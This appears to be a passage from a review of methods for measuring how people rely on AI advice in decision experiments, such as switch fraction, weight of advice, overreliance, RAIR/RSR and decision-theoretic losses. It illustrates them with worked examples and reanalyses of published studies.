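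*Why not both?* (2023) examined how people respond to different kinds of information about a model's uncertainty. Switching to the model's answer improved accuracy in all four conditions, by 15% to 41%, which the researchers needed the correct answers to establish. How often people switched depended on their confidence in their own answer as well as on the model. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, they switched in 60% of trials if they saw only the uncertainty of the individual prediction, and in 89% if they also knew how often the model was right when it made that kind of prediction.

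Not every switch results from the advice. A person who is torn between two options may change their answer on a second look, and if their first answer differed from the AI's, any change will match the AI's answer. Jones and colleagues estimated that guessing alone would have produced many of the switches in their student experiment. Researchers can measure how often people switch without advice by having a control group answer twice on their own.

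Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, try to isolate the AI's effect by comparing agreement before and after the advice. Their influence index is a measure of agreement between the user's final answers and the AI's, minus the same measure for the user's first answers. Across four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, final agreement was as high as 81%, but the highest influence index was 0.27, for reading X-rays. The subtraction removes agreement from before the advice but doesn't show whether the user's answers improved. In plain percentages, agreement rises by 24 points in both group A and group B, from 60% to 84%.

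Campagner and colleagues point out that the switch fraction also usually has a wider margin of error, because it uses only some of the decisions. If someone makes 40 decisions and initially disagrees with the AI in six, a single switch changes their score by almost 17 percentage points. The switch fraction is undefined for someone who never initially disagrees.

The definition of "switch fraction" is not quite settled. Campagner and colleagues divide switches by initial disagreements when they review earlier work, but in their own framework they use the term for a measure whose denominator is all the recommendations given.

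Both fractions remain common despite these limits. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight used the agreement fraction and seven or eight used the switch fraction (their table lists seven, but their text gives eight). These counts understate how widely researchers use the two measures, because the review excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy. Only one of the 22 experiments used weight of advice, probably because nearly all the tasks asked people to choose between categories and only one asked for a number.

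### Weight of advice

A numerical estimate can move part of the way toward the advice. Psychologists who study human advisors have therefore usually asked people to estimate quantities, such as the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* explains that this makes it possible to measure advice-taking on a continuous scale. The usual measure, which goes back to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer, is

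weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, they have moved 15 of the 20 units towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. Their final estimate is an average that gives the advice a weight of 75% and their first estimate 25%. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the advice completely. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would give 1.33 here.

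When people choose between two options, weight of advice gives no more information than the switch fraction. Anyone who first disagrees with the AI either switches, for a weight of 1, or stays, for a weight of 0, and the average of these weights is the switch fraction.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used weight of advice to test the common belief that people distrust algorithms. In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and estimated again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the other half read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's estimates. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people.

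The same pattern appeared when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive or funny one person would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

Because the advice was identical and only its label changed, these experiments are good evidence that the label influenced people. Whether people gave the advice enough weight is a separate question. Logg and colleagues cite a standard result that people should generally average their own estimate with one from a randomly chosen person, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35. The 163-pound advice was the average of 415 earlier estimates, so it deserved a weight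 above 0.5. By that standard, participants underused even the advice they thought came from an algorithm.

The correct weight in the photograph was 164 pounds, so moving toward the advice generally made people more accurate. But weight of advice would have been the same if the advice had been badly wrong. The person who moved from 40 to 55 has reduced their error from 20 to 5 if the right answer is 60, but has increased it from zero to 15 if the right answer is 40.

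### Faults in the ratio

Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the person's first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, even though the advice may have made the person more certain. In the photograph experiment, participants' average confidence that they were within 10 pounds of the right answer rose from 71% to 80% after advice from the algorithm, and from 71% to 75% after advice from people.

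Small gaps between the first estimate and the advice can also produce extreme weights. Someone who moves from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 has a weight of 3, although they changed their estimate by only three units. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first estimate and truncates the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. The study also tests how its results change under other rules, which is sensible because the cutoff is arbitrary.

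Logg and colleagues similarly changed values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. This prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but it also discards information. A person who moves from 40 to 70 after advice of 60 has gone past the advice and has a weight of 1.5, but truncation changes it to 1, the same weight as for someone who adopted the advice exactly.

Weight of advice is negative when people move away from the advice, but only if researchers calculate the ratio without absolute value signs. Someone who goes from 40 to 25 after advice of 60 scores −0.75 without the signs and 0.75 with them, the same as someone who goes from 40 to 55. Campagner and colleagues include the signs in their formula, so it can't produce a negative weight, yet they write that a negative weight suggests the user discarded the advice. Truncation replaces −0.75 with 0, which gives a person who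 moved away from the advice the same score as one who ignored it.

An average weight can also hide how individuals used the advice. Suppose ten people first estimate 40 and receive advice of 60, and the right answer is 50. If all ten move halfway, their average weight is 0.5 and all their final estimates are right. If five adopt the advice and five ignore it, the average weight is still 0.5, but every final estimate is wrong by 10.

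In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, the average weight for the algorithm's advice was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so participants were probably bunched toward the two ends, with some mostly keeping their own estimates and others mostly adopting the algorithm's. It would be a mistake to say that the typical participant moved 45% of the way toward the advice.

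Comparing advisors by the weight people give their advice can mislead if one advisor's advice is further from people's first estimates. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes an experiment by Minson and colleagues in which people gave less weight to more distant advice. Users could therefore give less weight on average to an assistant that often contradicts them than to one that mostly confirms their estimates, even if they think equally well of both. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same advice, and they also found no relation between people's first estimates and the weight they gave the advice.

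### Estimating the weight by regression

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also estimates a single weight, *w*, from all the rounds together. Each change in a participant's estimate is predicted as *w* times the gap between the advice and the first estimate, and *w* is the value between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest total squared error. Apart from the limits on *w*, this is the same as averaging the separate ratios after weighting each by the square of its gap.

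Suppose a person moves 15 units when the gap is 20, and doesn't move at all when the gap is five. The simple average of the two weights, 0.75 and 0, is 0.375. The pooled weight is (0.75 × 400 + 0 × 25) / 425, or about 0.71. Rounds with tiny gaps have almost no effect on the pooled weight, so researchers don't need to exclude them, and a gap of zero doesn't cause division by zero. But a few rounds with very large gaps can largely determine the result. If people give less weight to distant advice, the pooled weight will also tend to be lower than the simple average.

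Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) develop this approach further in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*. They argue that the traditional ratio causes several measurement problems and restricts the experiments researchers can run. They fit a statistical model of how the first estimate and the advice contribute to the final estimate, instead of calculating a ratio for each answer. The weight in this model can differ between individuals and tasks, so researchers can see how much people vary as well as the average weight. The model can also include several pieces of advice at once.

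Rebholz and colleagues used a different method and again found Logg and colleagues' main result, that people gave more weight to algorithmic advice. Schreiner et al. (2024) have since used the regression weights in *Time for an update* to study how people revise their beliefs in response to scientific evidence.

In an earlier reanalysis, Rebholz (2023) applied the method to Logg and colleagues' experiment comparing lay people with national security experts. The experts gave advice less weight than the lay people did. Lay people gave more weight to an algorithm than to other people, while the experts made no such distinction. Logg and colleagues had found that the experts' lower reliance on the algorithm made them less accurate. They needed the correct answers to show this, because a regression weight of advice, like the original ratio, measures only how far people moved toward the advice.

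## Scores for appropriate reliance

Researchers who know the correct answers can judge whether people were right to follow an AI, as well as how much they followed it. They use several scores for this, and a group that looks careless by one can look careful by another.

### Eight combinations of answers

In a sequential experiment, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows the number of decisions in each combination for groups A and B from the earlier 100-decision example. The two groups switched equally often but on different decisions.

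| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Group A | Group B | Traditional scheme | Appropriateness scheme | Dominance scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | Overreliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 | Appropriate | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
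| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | 24 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | 10 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 | Underreliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | 50 | Appropriate | No label | Beneficial reliance |

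The names of the schemes come from Raees and Papangelis. The traditional scheme ignores the first answer, so researchers can also apply it to concurrent experiments.

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed the appropriateness scheme, which labels only the decisions where the user and the AI initially disagreed. A follow-up, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), explains why. If the user and the AI agree from the start and the user keeps the answer, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The researchers also see an ethical difference between a mistake that AI advice led someone to make and one the person would have made anyway.

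*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dominance scheme, which labels all eight combinations according to whether the outcome was good or bad. In this scheme, a user who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would call appropriate reliance. The paper also links each combination to a psychological bias, such as automation bias when someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The counts alone can't establish these causes, since a doctor may reject right advice after careful but mistaken reasoning.

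The eight combinations fit two-option questions best. Suppose the right answer is C, the user first chooses A, the AI recommends B and the user switches to B. This user followed bad advice, but the table lists the first answer, the advice and the final answer as wrong, the same as for someone who chose B from the start. The appropriateness scheme leaves out both cases.

### Overreliance, underreliance, RAIR and RSR

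The traditional scheme gives two rates:

overreliance = final answers that match wrong advice / all wrong advice

underreliance = final answers that reject right advice / all right advice

The appropriateness scheme gives relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / wrong first answers followed by right advice

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / right first answers followed by wrong advice

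| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 16/20 = 80% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Underreliance | 12/80 = 15% | 6/80 = 7.5% |
| RAIR | 18/30 = 60% | 24/30 = 80% |
| RSR | 4/10 = 40% | 10/10 = 100% |

Ten of the 16 cases of overreliance in group A are errors the users had already made alone. Group B made the same ten errors, so its overreliance is 50% even though its users never switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

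Overreliance can also fall while decisions get worse. If group A had ignored the AI completely, its overreliance would have dropped from 80% to 50%, the same as group B's, but its correct answers would have dropped from 72 to 60. Its underreliance would have risen from 15% to 37.5%, so researchers need to report both. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance but only 8 reported underreliance, although some of the others may have measured the same behavior with RAIR.

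RAIR and RSR also have to be read together. RAIR is how often people switch when the AI is right and they are wrong, and 1 − RSR is how often they switch when the AI is wrong and they are right. If these two rates are equal, then RAIR + RSR = 1, and people show no ability to tell good advice from bad. Group A's scores add up to 1, as do those of someone who always switches (1 + 0), never switches (0 + 1) or decides by coin toss (0.5 + 0.5). Group B's scores add up to 1.8. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same comparison in signal detection terms.

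Schemmer and colleagues (2022) instead proposed that reliance is appropriate when both scores are higher than random choices would produce. That is too strict as a test of judgment. Someone with a RAIR of 95% and an RSR of 45% fails it because random choices would produce an RSR of 50%, yet this person follows right advice 95% of the time and wrong advice only 55% of the time.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also lists the accuracy of final answers after an initial disagreement, which is 22/40 (55%) for group A and 34/40 (85%) for group B. This score is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by how many decisions each is based on. If the AI is usually right in these disagreements, a high RAIR can therefore keep the score high even when RSR is poor.

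Researchers don't always define "overreliance" the same way. *Adjust for Trust* counts it only among initial disagreements, which would give group A 6/10, or 60%, instead of 80%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from two AI systems, reports that teams were misled 1.7% of the times they were initially correct. If those times include questions the AI also got right, as the wording suggests, the equivalent for group A is 6/60, or 10%.

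Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used the traditional scheme, ten used the appropriateness scheme and two used the dominance scheme. A finding that an explanation reduces overreliance doesn't necessarily conflict with another experiment's finding that it leaves RSR unchanged. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices (lay people or crowd workers), and about 45% gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. The experiments averaged 309 participants.

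### An experiment with fake hotel reviews

A 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues illustrates RAIR and RSR. They recruited 200 people online and excluded one. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. For 99 of them, the display also highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction.

The AI was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but the researchers chose eight that it classified correctly and eight that it got wrong, so half of the advice participants saw was wrong. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave no feedback during the 16 reviews.

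| Result | Prediction only | Prediction with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| RAIR + RSR | 101.46% | 108.32% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

People in the first group kept their first answers about 72% of the time when the AI was wrong and about 70% of the time when it was right. They were reluctant to change their minds, and their choices show almost no ability to judge the advice. Schemmer and colleagues, however, interpret the group's RSR of 71.87% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice to a high degree.

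Highlighting raised RAIR by about nine points (p = 0.05), while the two-point fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). The researchers argue that people can't simply have accepted more advice, because that would have lowered RSR significantly. The nonsignificant result is weak support for this argument, since it is compatible with anything from a ten-point fall in RSR to a five-point rise.

The accuracy figures are better evidence for their view. Advice raised accuracy by 2.45 points in the group with highlighting and lowered it by 1.56 points in the group without it, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Accepting more advice indiscriminately should have slightly reduced accuracy, because people's first answers were right more often than the AI's predictions, which were right half the time.

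By this point, Schemmer and colleagues had also adopted a stricter definition, under which reliance is appropriate only if a person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither group achieved this. The paper gives a condition for it:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

Here IA is the number of decisions where only the user is correct at first, and CA is the number where only the AI is correct. The left side is the number of AI errors the user avoids, and the right side is the number of times the user rejects correct advice. In the 100-decision example, group A fails the test (4 against 12), and its final score of 72 is below the 80 that the AI gets alone. Group B passes (10 against 6) with a final score of 84.

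However, the condition only establishes that the pair is more accurate than the AI alone. The group without highlighting appears to meet it, because these participants were right more often than the AI before the advice (so IA is larger than CA) and their RSR of 71.87% is slightly higher than 1 − RAIR (70.41%). Yet the advice made them less accurate. For the pair to be more accurate than the user alone, it must also satisfy RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA, which means that switching corrects more errors than it introduces.

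### Clinicians in six diagnostic settings

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled results from more than 300 medical professionals, whereas most reliance experiments use novices. Twelve radiologists read knee MRI scans, seven orthopedic specialists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, and 21 clinicians classified heart recordings (ECGs). Another 274 professionals took part in three studies of endoscopy videos. They all gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which was right 70% to 80% of the time.

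When the AI's answer differed from their own, the clinicians switched to it 28% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues report errors in each direction as log-odds ratios. The pooled results convert roughly to an RSR of more than 80% and a RAIR of about one third, which means the clinicians seldom gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one but rejected about two out of three corrections. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse of these systems was a bigger problem than misuse.

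The pooled figures combine two groups that behaved very differently. By the same conversion, the radiologists accepted about 15% of the AI's corrections, while the orthopedic specialists accepted about three quarters. The orthopedic figure is imprecise because it is based on only seven specialists with 12 images each.

Accuracy still improved, by two points according to the paper's abstract and 3.5 points according to its results section. It rose even in two settings where the AI was less accurate than the average clinician. Accepting all the advice in those settings would have lowered accuracy, so the clinicians must have used some judgment about when to switch.

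The hotel experiment also produced a low RAIR and a fairly high RSR. Both studies used a sequential design, which may have made participants less willing to change their answers. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own experiment.

### Too few informative decisions

The switch fraction is imprecise when there are few disagreements. RSR is even less precise because it uses only decisions where the user is right and the AI is wrong, which are rare when the AI is accurate. If a user is right 90% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, 100 decisions will include only four or five such cases.

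The AI in the hotel experiment was wrong half the time, but each score still depended on only about four decisions per participant. If the AI had kept its normal accuracy of 86%, RSR would have depended on about one.

Campagner and colleagues criticize RAIR and RSR for using so few decisions, and propose odds ratios calculated from all of them. Their measure of automation bias takes the odds that a decision is a right answer given up for wrong advice, and divides them by the odds that it is a right answer kept despite wrong advice. For group A, this is (6/94) / (4/96), or 1.53. A value above 1 means that users were misled more often than they resisted. (The paper equates a value of 1 with an RSR of 0, but it actually corresponds to an RSR of 50%.)

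They argue that using all 100 decisions instead of ten can make the estimate more precise. But the other 90 decisions contain almost no information about how people respond to wrong advice when they are right, and the ratio stays close to 6/4 however many of them an experiment adds. The 95% confidence interval for group A, calculated with the variance formula that Cabitza and colleagues use, runs from about 0.4 to 5.6, so the data are compatible with users mostly resisting wrong advice or mostly giving in to it. Narrowing that interval substantially requires more cases in which the user is right and the AI is wrong.

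### Agreements left out

RAIR and RSR also exclude the 60 decisions in the example where the user and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues have good reason not to call these reliance, but advice can affect people even when it matches their first answer.

People sometimes abandon a right answer after the AI has confirmed it. Campagner and colleagues subtract the number of harmful changes from the number of helpful ones and divide by the total number of changes. Among the less confident specialists in the X-ray study, the result was −0.06, so slightly more changes were harmful than helpful. Counting only changes toward the AI's answer in the numerator gave +0.07. The difference between the two scores came mostly from specialists who dropped a right answer that the AI shared. Only a few people were in this group, but RAIR and RSR would not count this behavior in a study of any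 size.

Agreement from an AI can also make people more likely to keep a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when one of the two AI systems confirmed a team's wrong answer, underreliance on the other's correct advice rose to 64.5%. A single AI that confirmed a doctor's wrong answer might similarly discourage the doctor from ordering another test, but this would not change RAIR or RSR.

To bring these cases back in, Campagner and colleagues use changes in confidence. Their appropriate reliance score is the share of all decisions in which one of the following happens:

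- The user switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.
- The user ends with a right answer although the AI was wrong.
- The user and the AI are both right, and the user becomes more confident.
- The user and the AI are both wrong, and the user keeps the answer but becomes less confident.

This addresses a gap, but the score can depend more on confidence ratings than on decisions. Group B made the right final choice in 34 of its 40 disagreements. Its score would be 34% if its confidence never changed in the other 60 decisions, and 94% if its confidence always moved in the right direction. The range for group A is 22% to 82%, so A could easily outscore B despite being worse at judging advice. A clinician who is right and already fully confident also gets no credit when the AI agrees, because their confidence can't rise.

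Cabitza and colleagues report a pooled score of 0.28 for the clinicians, which is in the band they label "poor". The AI contradicted the clinicians in only 27% of cases, so in most of the scored decisions the two agreed and the clinicians could earn credit only by changing their confidence. The score therefore doesn't mean that clinicians mishandled advice 72% of the time.

The score also differs between two papers that define it in the same way and draw on largely the same studies. Campagner and colleagues report 0.51 overall and 0.52 for the ECG study, while Cabitza and colleagues report 0.28 and 0.17. On the scale Cabitza and colleagues use, 0.52 is "very good" and 0.17 is "insufficient". Missing confidence ratings may explain the ECG gap, since neither paper clearly reports any for that study. The scores for the MRI study are almost identical, at 0.28 and 0.27.

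Campagner and colleagues also define appropriate influence, a refinement that compares the appropriate reliance score with the score expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The result was −0.05 overall and −0.59 for the MRI study, where it suggests that radiologists used the AI much less appropriately than if they had answered at random. But the calculation assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall and never stays the same. Ratings on a six-point scale will often stay the same, and a user whose rating doesn't change gets less credit than the chance baseline. The negative results may therefore be partly due to unchanged ratings.

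Confirmation may have practical value too, for example if it lets a clinician finish a routine case sooner. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that judging clinical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance or task performance misses other ways it can help clinicians.

### The error rate is the researcher's choice

Researchers usually decide how often the AI will be wrong, and their choices vary widely. The AI was wrong on 7.5% of trials in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 29% or 36% in *Adjust for Trust* and 50% in the hotel experiment.

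RAIR and RSR are less sensitive than overall accuracy to how often the AI is right, because each is calculated only from decisions where the AI was right or only from those where it was wrong. But people change their behavior when they notice errors, as Yin and colleagues found when they varied a model's accuracy. Users of an AI that rarely fails have less reason to be suspicious, so an RSR measured with an AI that is often wrong may be too high for them. Schemmer and colleagues limited this problem by giving participants no feedback, although they could still notice implausible predictions.

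The consequences of the same behavior depend on the AI's error rate. Suppose the hotel participants who saw highlighted words had kept the same RAIR and RSR but worked with the AI at its normal 86% accuracy. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, their accuracy would have risen from 54% to about 67%, compared with a gain of 2.45 points in the experiment. But they would have been 19 points less accurate than the AI alone, whereas in the experiment they were six points more accurate. The same two scores would therefore be a reason to encourage people to switch more in normal use, but not in the experiment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker.

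The kinds of errors an AI makes matter as well as their number. An AI trained mostly on healthy patients may often miss a rare disease but seldom raise a false alarm, and users may find one kind of mistake easier to spot than the other. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses RAIR and RSR to study how such imbalances between outcomes affect reliance. Schemmer and colleagues selected equal numbers of each kind of error, so they measured how people respond to a mixture they may never encounter in practice.

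### Changes over time

These scores are usually averages over a session. Suppose two users each face ten decisions where they are right and the AI is wrong. One follows the AI in the first five and resists it in the last five, while the other does the reverse. Both have an RSR of 50%, although the first seems to be learning and the second may be growing complacent.

Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measured reliance one interaction at a time and paid little attention to how it develops. Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that their own studies were static, but say researchers could calculate the same measures repeatedly as people gain experience. RSR is already based on few informative decisions, and calculating it repeatedly leaves even fewer for each score. Splitting the ten decisions into two halves is enough to tell the two users apart, but a single decision then changes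 each score by 20 points. A gradual shift from 80% to 60% would be one extra mistake, which could easily be chance.

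## How an ideal decision-maker would use the advice

Overreliance rates, RAIR and RSR all depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the user couldn't know when deciding. Someone who sensibly follows a very reliable AI can therefore score badly on the few occasions when it fails. Researchers who object to this scoring compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

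### Sensible decisions with bad outcomes

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications with identical details. An AI predicts that neither borrower will default, and the lender follows its advice both times. The first borrower repays and the second defaults. Scored by outcome, the first decision counts as appropriate reliance and the second as overreliance, although nothing distinguished the two applications when the lender decided.

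Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when one would expect the AI to do better than the person, and rejecting it otherwise. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong.

In the 100-decision example from earlier sections, the user and the AI disagree 40 times, and the AI is right in 30 of those cases. Someone who sees only the two answers can't tell which 30, so the best policy is to follow the AI every time, which gives 80 right answers. That policy means following all 20 of the AI's wrong answers, so the user's overreliance is 100% and their RSR is zero, the worst possible scores.

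Outcome scores can also mislead a designer about what to fix. Group A would have got eight more answers right by accepting all the advice, yet overreliance looks like its bigger problem because 16 of its 28 errors came from accepting wrong advice and 12 from rejecting right advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman) describes the same contradiction in published studies. People with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more, but researchers trace most of the loss to accepting wrong advice.

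When decisions are scored by outcome, the effect of luck on accuracy averages out over many decisions, and a randomized experiment can still show that one display leads to more right answers than another. But someone who always follows the AI has an overreliance rate of 100% however many decisions they make.

One difficulty with strategy-graded reliance is deciding what information the expectation should use. Someone who knows only the two parties' overall track records will always follow the same one, and so can't be more accurate than the better party. Details of the case can help. For example, experienced photographers usually use automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it can go wrong. The AI's answer can help too, since someone who knows that an AI seldom gives false positives can accept its positive findings and examine only the negative ones.

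### The framework

Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman start by defining the decision problem. The analyst has to specify what is uncertain, what the person can choose, what information they see, how that information relates to the truth, and the payoff for each combination of choice and outcome.

A later paper by the same team, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Going without one in the rain is a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. If the chance of rain is 40%, the expected loss is 40 without the umbrella and 30 with it, so a rational person takes it. An AI that predicted the more likely outcome would predict dry weather, and the person would be right to act against that prediction.

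To apply this to reliance, the 2024 framework treats the task as a choice between the answer the person would give alone and the AI's answer. The ideal decision-maker sees both answers and the details of the case, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The analyst then calculates five quantities.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which the person ends with the AI's answer |
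| Rational baseline (R₀) | Average payoff from always using the AI's answer or always using the person's own, whichever is higher |
| Rational benchmark (R) | Highest expected payoff from choosing between the two answers case by case |
| Mis-reliant rational benchmark (Rᵐ) | Highest expected payoff for an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the person did |
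| Behavioral performance (B) | Average payoff the person actually achieved |

To find the mis-reliant benchmark, the analyst ranks the cases by how much the AI's expected payoff exceeds the person's. The constrained decision-maker accepts the AI's answer in the highest-ranked cases, as many times as the person accepted it.

The reliance level is the switch fraction under another name. In this framework, people over-rely when their level is above that of the ideal decision-maker and under-rely when it is below. The distance between the two levels doesn't show how much the difference matters, however. If the person and the AI are both just guessing, any reliance level from 0% to 100% gives the same poor result. The framework therefore measures losses in payoffs:

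reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. It leaves out the effect of how often the person follows the AI, because the constrained decision-maker used for comparison accepts the AI's answer equally often. The denominator is how much better an ideal decision-maker does by choosing between the two answers case by case than by always using the better source.

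### Two analyses of the same 100 decisions

Suppose each right answer in the 100-decision example earns one point. The losses depend on what the users could see. The first column of results applies if they saw only the two answers and the AI was equally likely to be right whichever answer it gave. The second applies if they also saw enough details of each case to work out which answer was right.

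| | Only the two answers are informative | Case details settle who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 80 | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | 80 | 90 |
| Ideal reliance level | 100% | 75% |
| Benchmark at 60% reliance | 72 | 84 |
| Group A (72 right): reliance loss | 8 | 6 |
| Group A: discrimination loss | 0 | 12 |
| Group B (84 right): reliance loss | 8 | 6 |
| Group B: discrimination loss | −12 | 0 |

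The table gives losses in points because an ideal decision-maker who sees only the two answers can't improve on always following the AI, which makes the denominator in the first column zero.

Group A behaves the same way in both columns. In the first, it loses eight points, all from following the AI too rarely, so a designer should encourage people to accept more advice. In the second, it loses 18 points, two thirds of them from following the AI in the wrong cases, so the designer should concentrate on helping people tell good advice from bad.

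Group B's negative loss in the first column means it beat the supposed ideal, so its members must have used something besides the two answers or been lucky. No group can be expected to beat the paper's own benchmark, because it includes the details of each case.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make a related split. Starting from the unaided person, they separate what the AI's answers could add from what the person loses by using them imperfectly. In the first column, the answers raise the best achievable score from 60 to 80, a possible gain of 20 points. Group A loses eight of those through imperfect use and gains 12. In this model, assistance makes decisions worse when the loss exceeds the possible gain. That can happen if the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who takes an AI's diagnosis as independent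 confirmation may count a test result twice, because the AI has already used it. The argument is purely theoretical, but it shows why an analyst calculating a benchmark shouldn't assume that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

### What the reanalysis of earlier experiments found

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies these measures to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations brought no detectable improvement, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely too much on the AI.

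According to the reanalysis, people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but the resulting reliance loss was very minor. Most of their total loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading them to trust it less in general would have gained them little. People beat the baseline in every condition but closed only a small part of the gap between it and the benchmark.

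In the second experiment, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by sometimes using a person's answer. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

In Lai and Tan's study, participants who saw the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the accuracy group had a smaller discrimination loss. This is surprising because a single accuracy figure can't show which reviews the AI gets wrong. Perhaps seeing the figure led people to override the AI only when they felt very sure.

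In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

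These results depend on how the researchers estimated the benchmark. When every case is a different text, there are no repeated cases to show how often the AI is right. The main analysis treats the sample as the full distribution of cases, which in the extreme gives the ideal decision-maker the correct answers. This use of hindsight can again inflate the discrimination loss, as in the second column of the table above. The researchers therefore also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. Discrimination was still the main source of loss in the LSAT experiment, so that finding doesn't seem to be caused by the method.

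Other data suggest that people may also rely too little on AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* pools more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, some of them from the same three studies. The AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. Per 100 decisions, they therefore got about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements right. They would have got 21 right by always following the AI, and about 15 by following it equally often but at random. This means people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to make up for how rarely they changed their minds.

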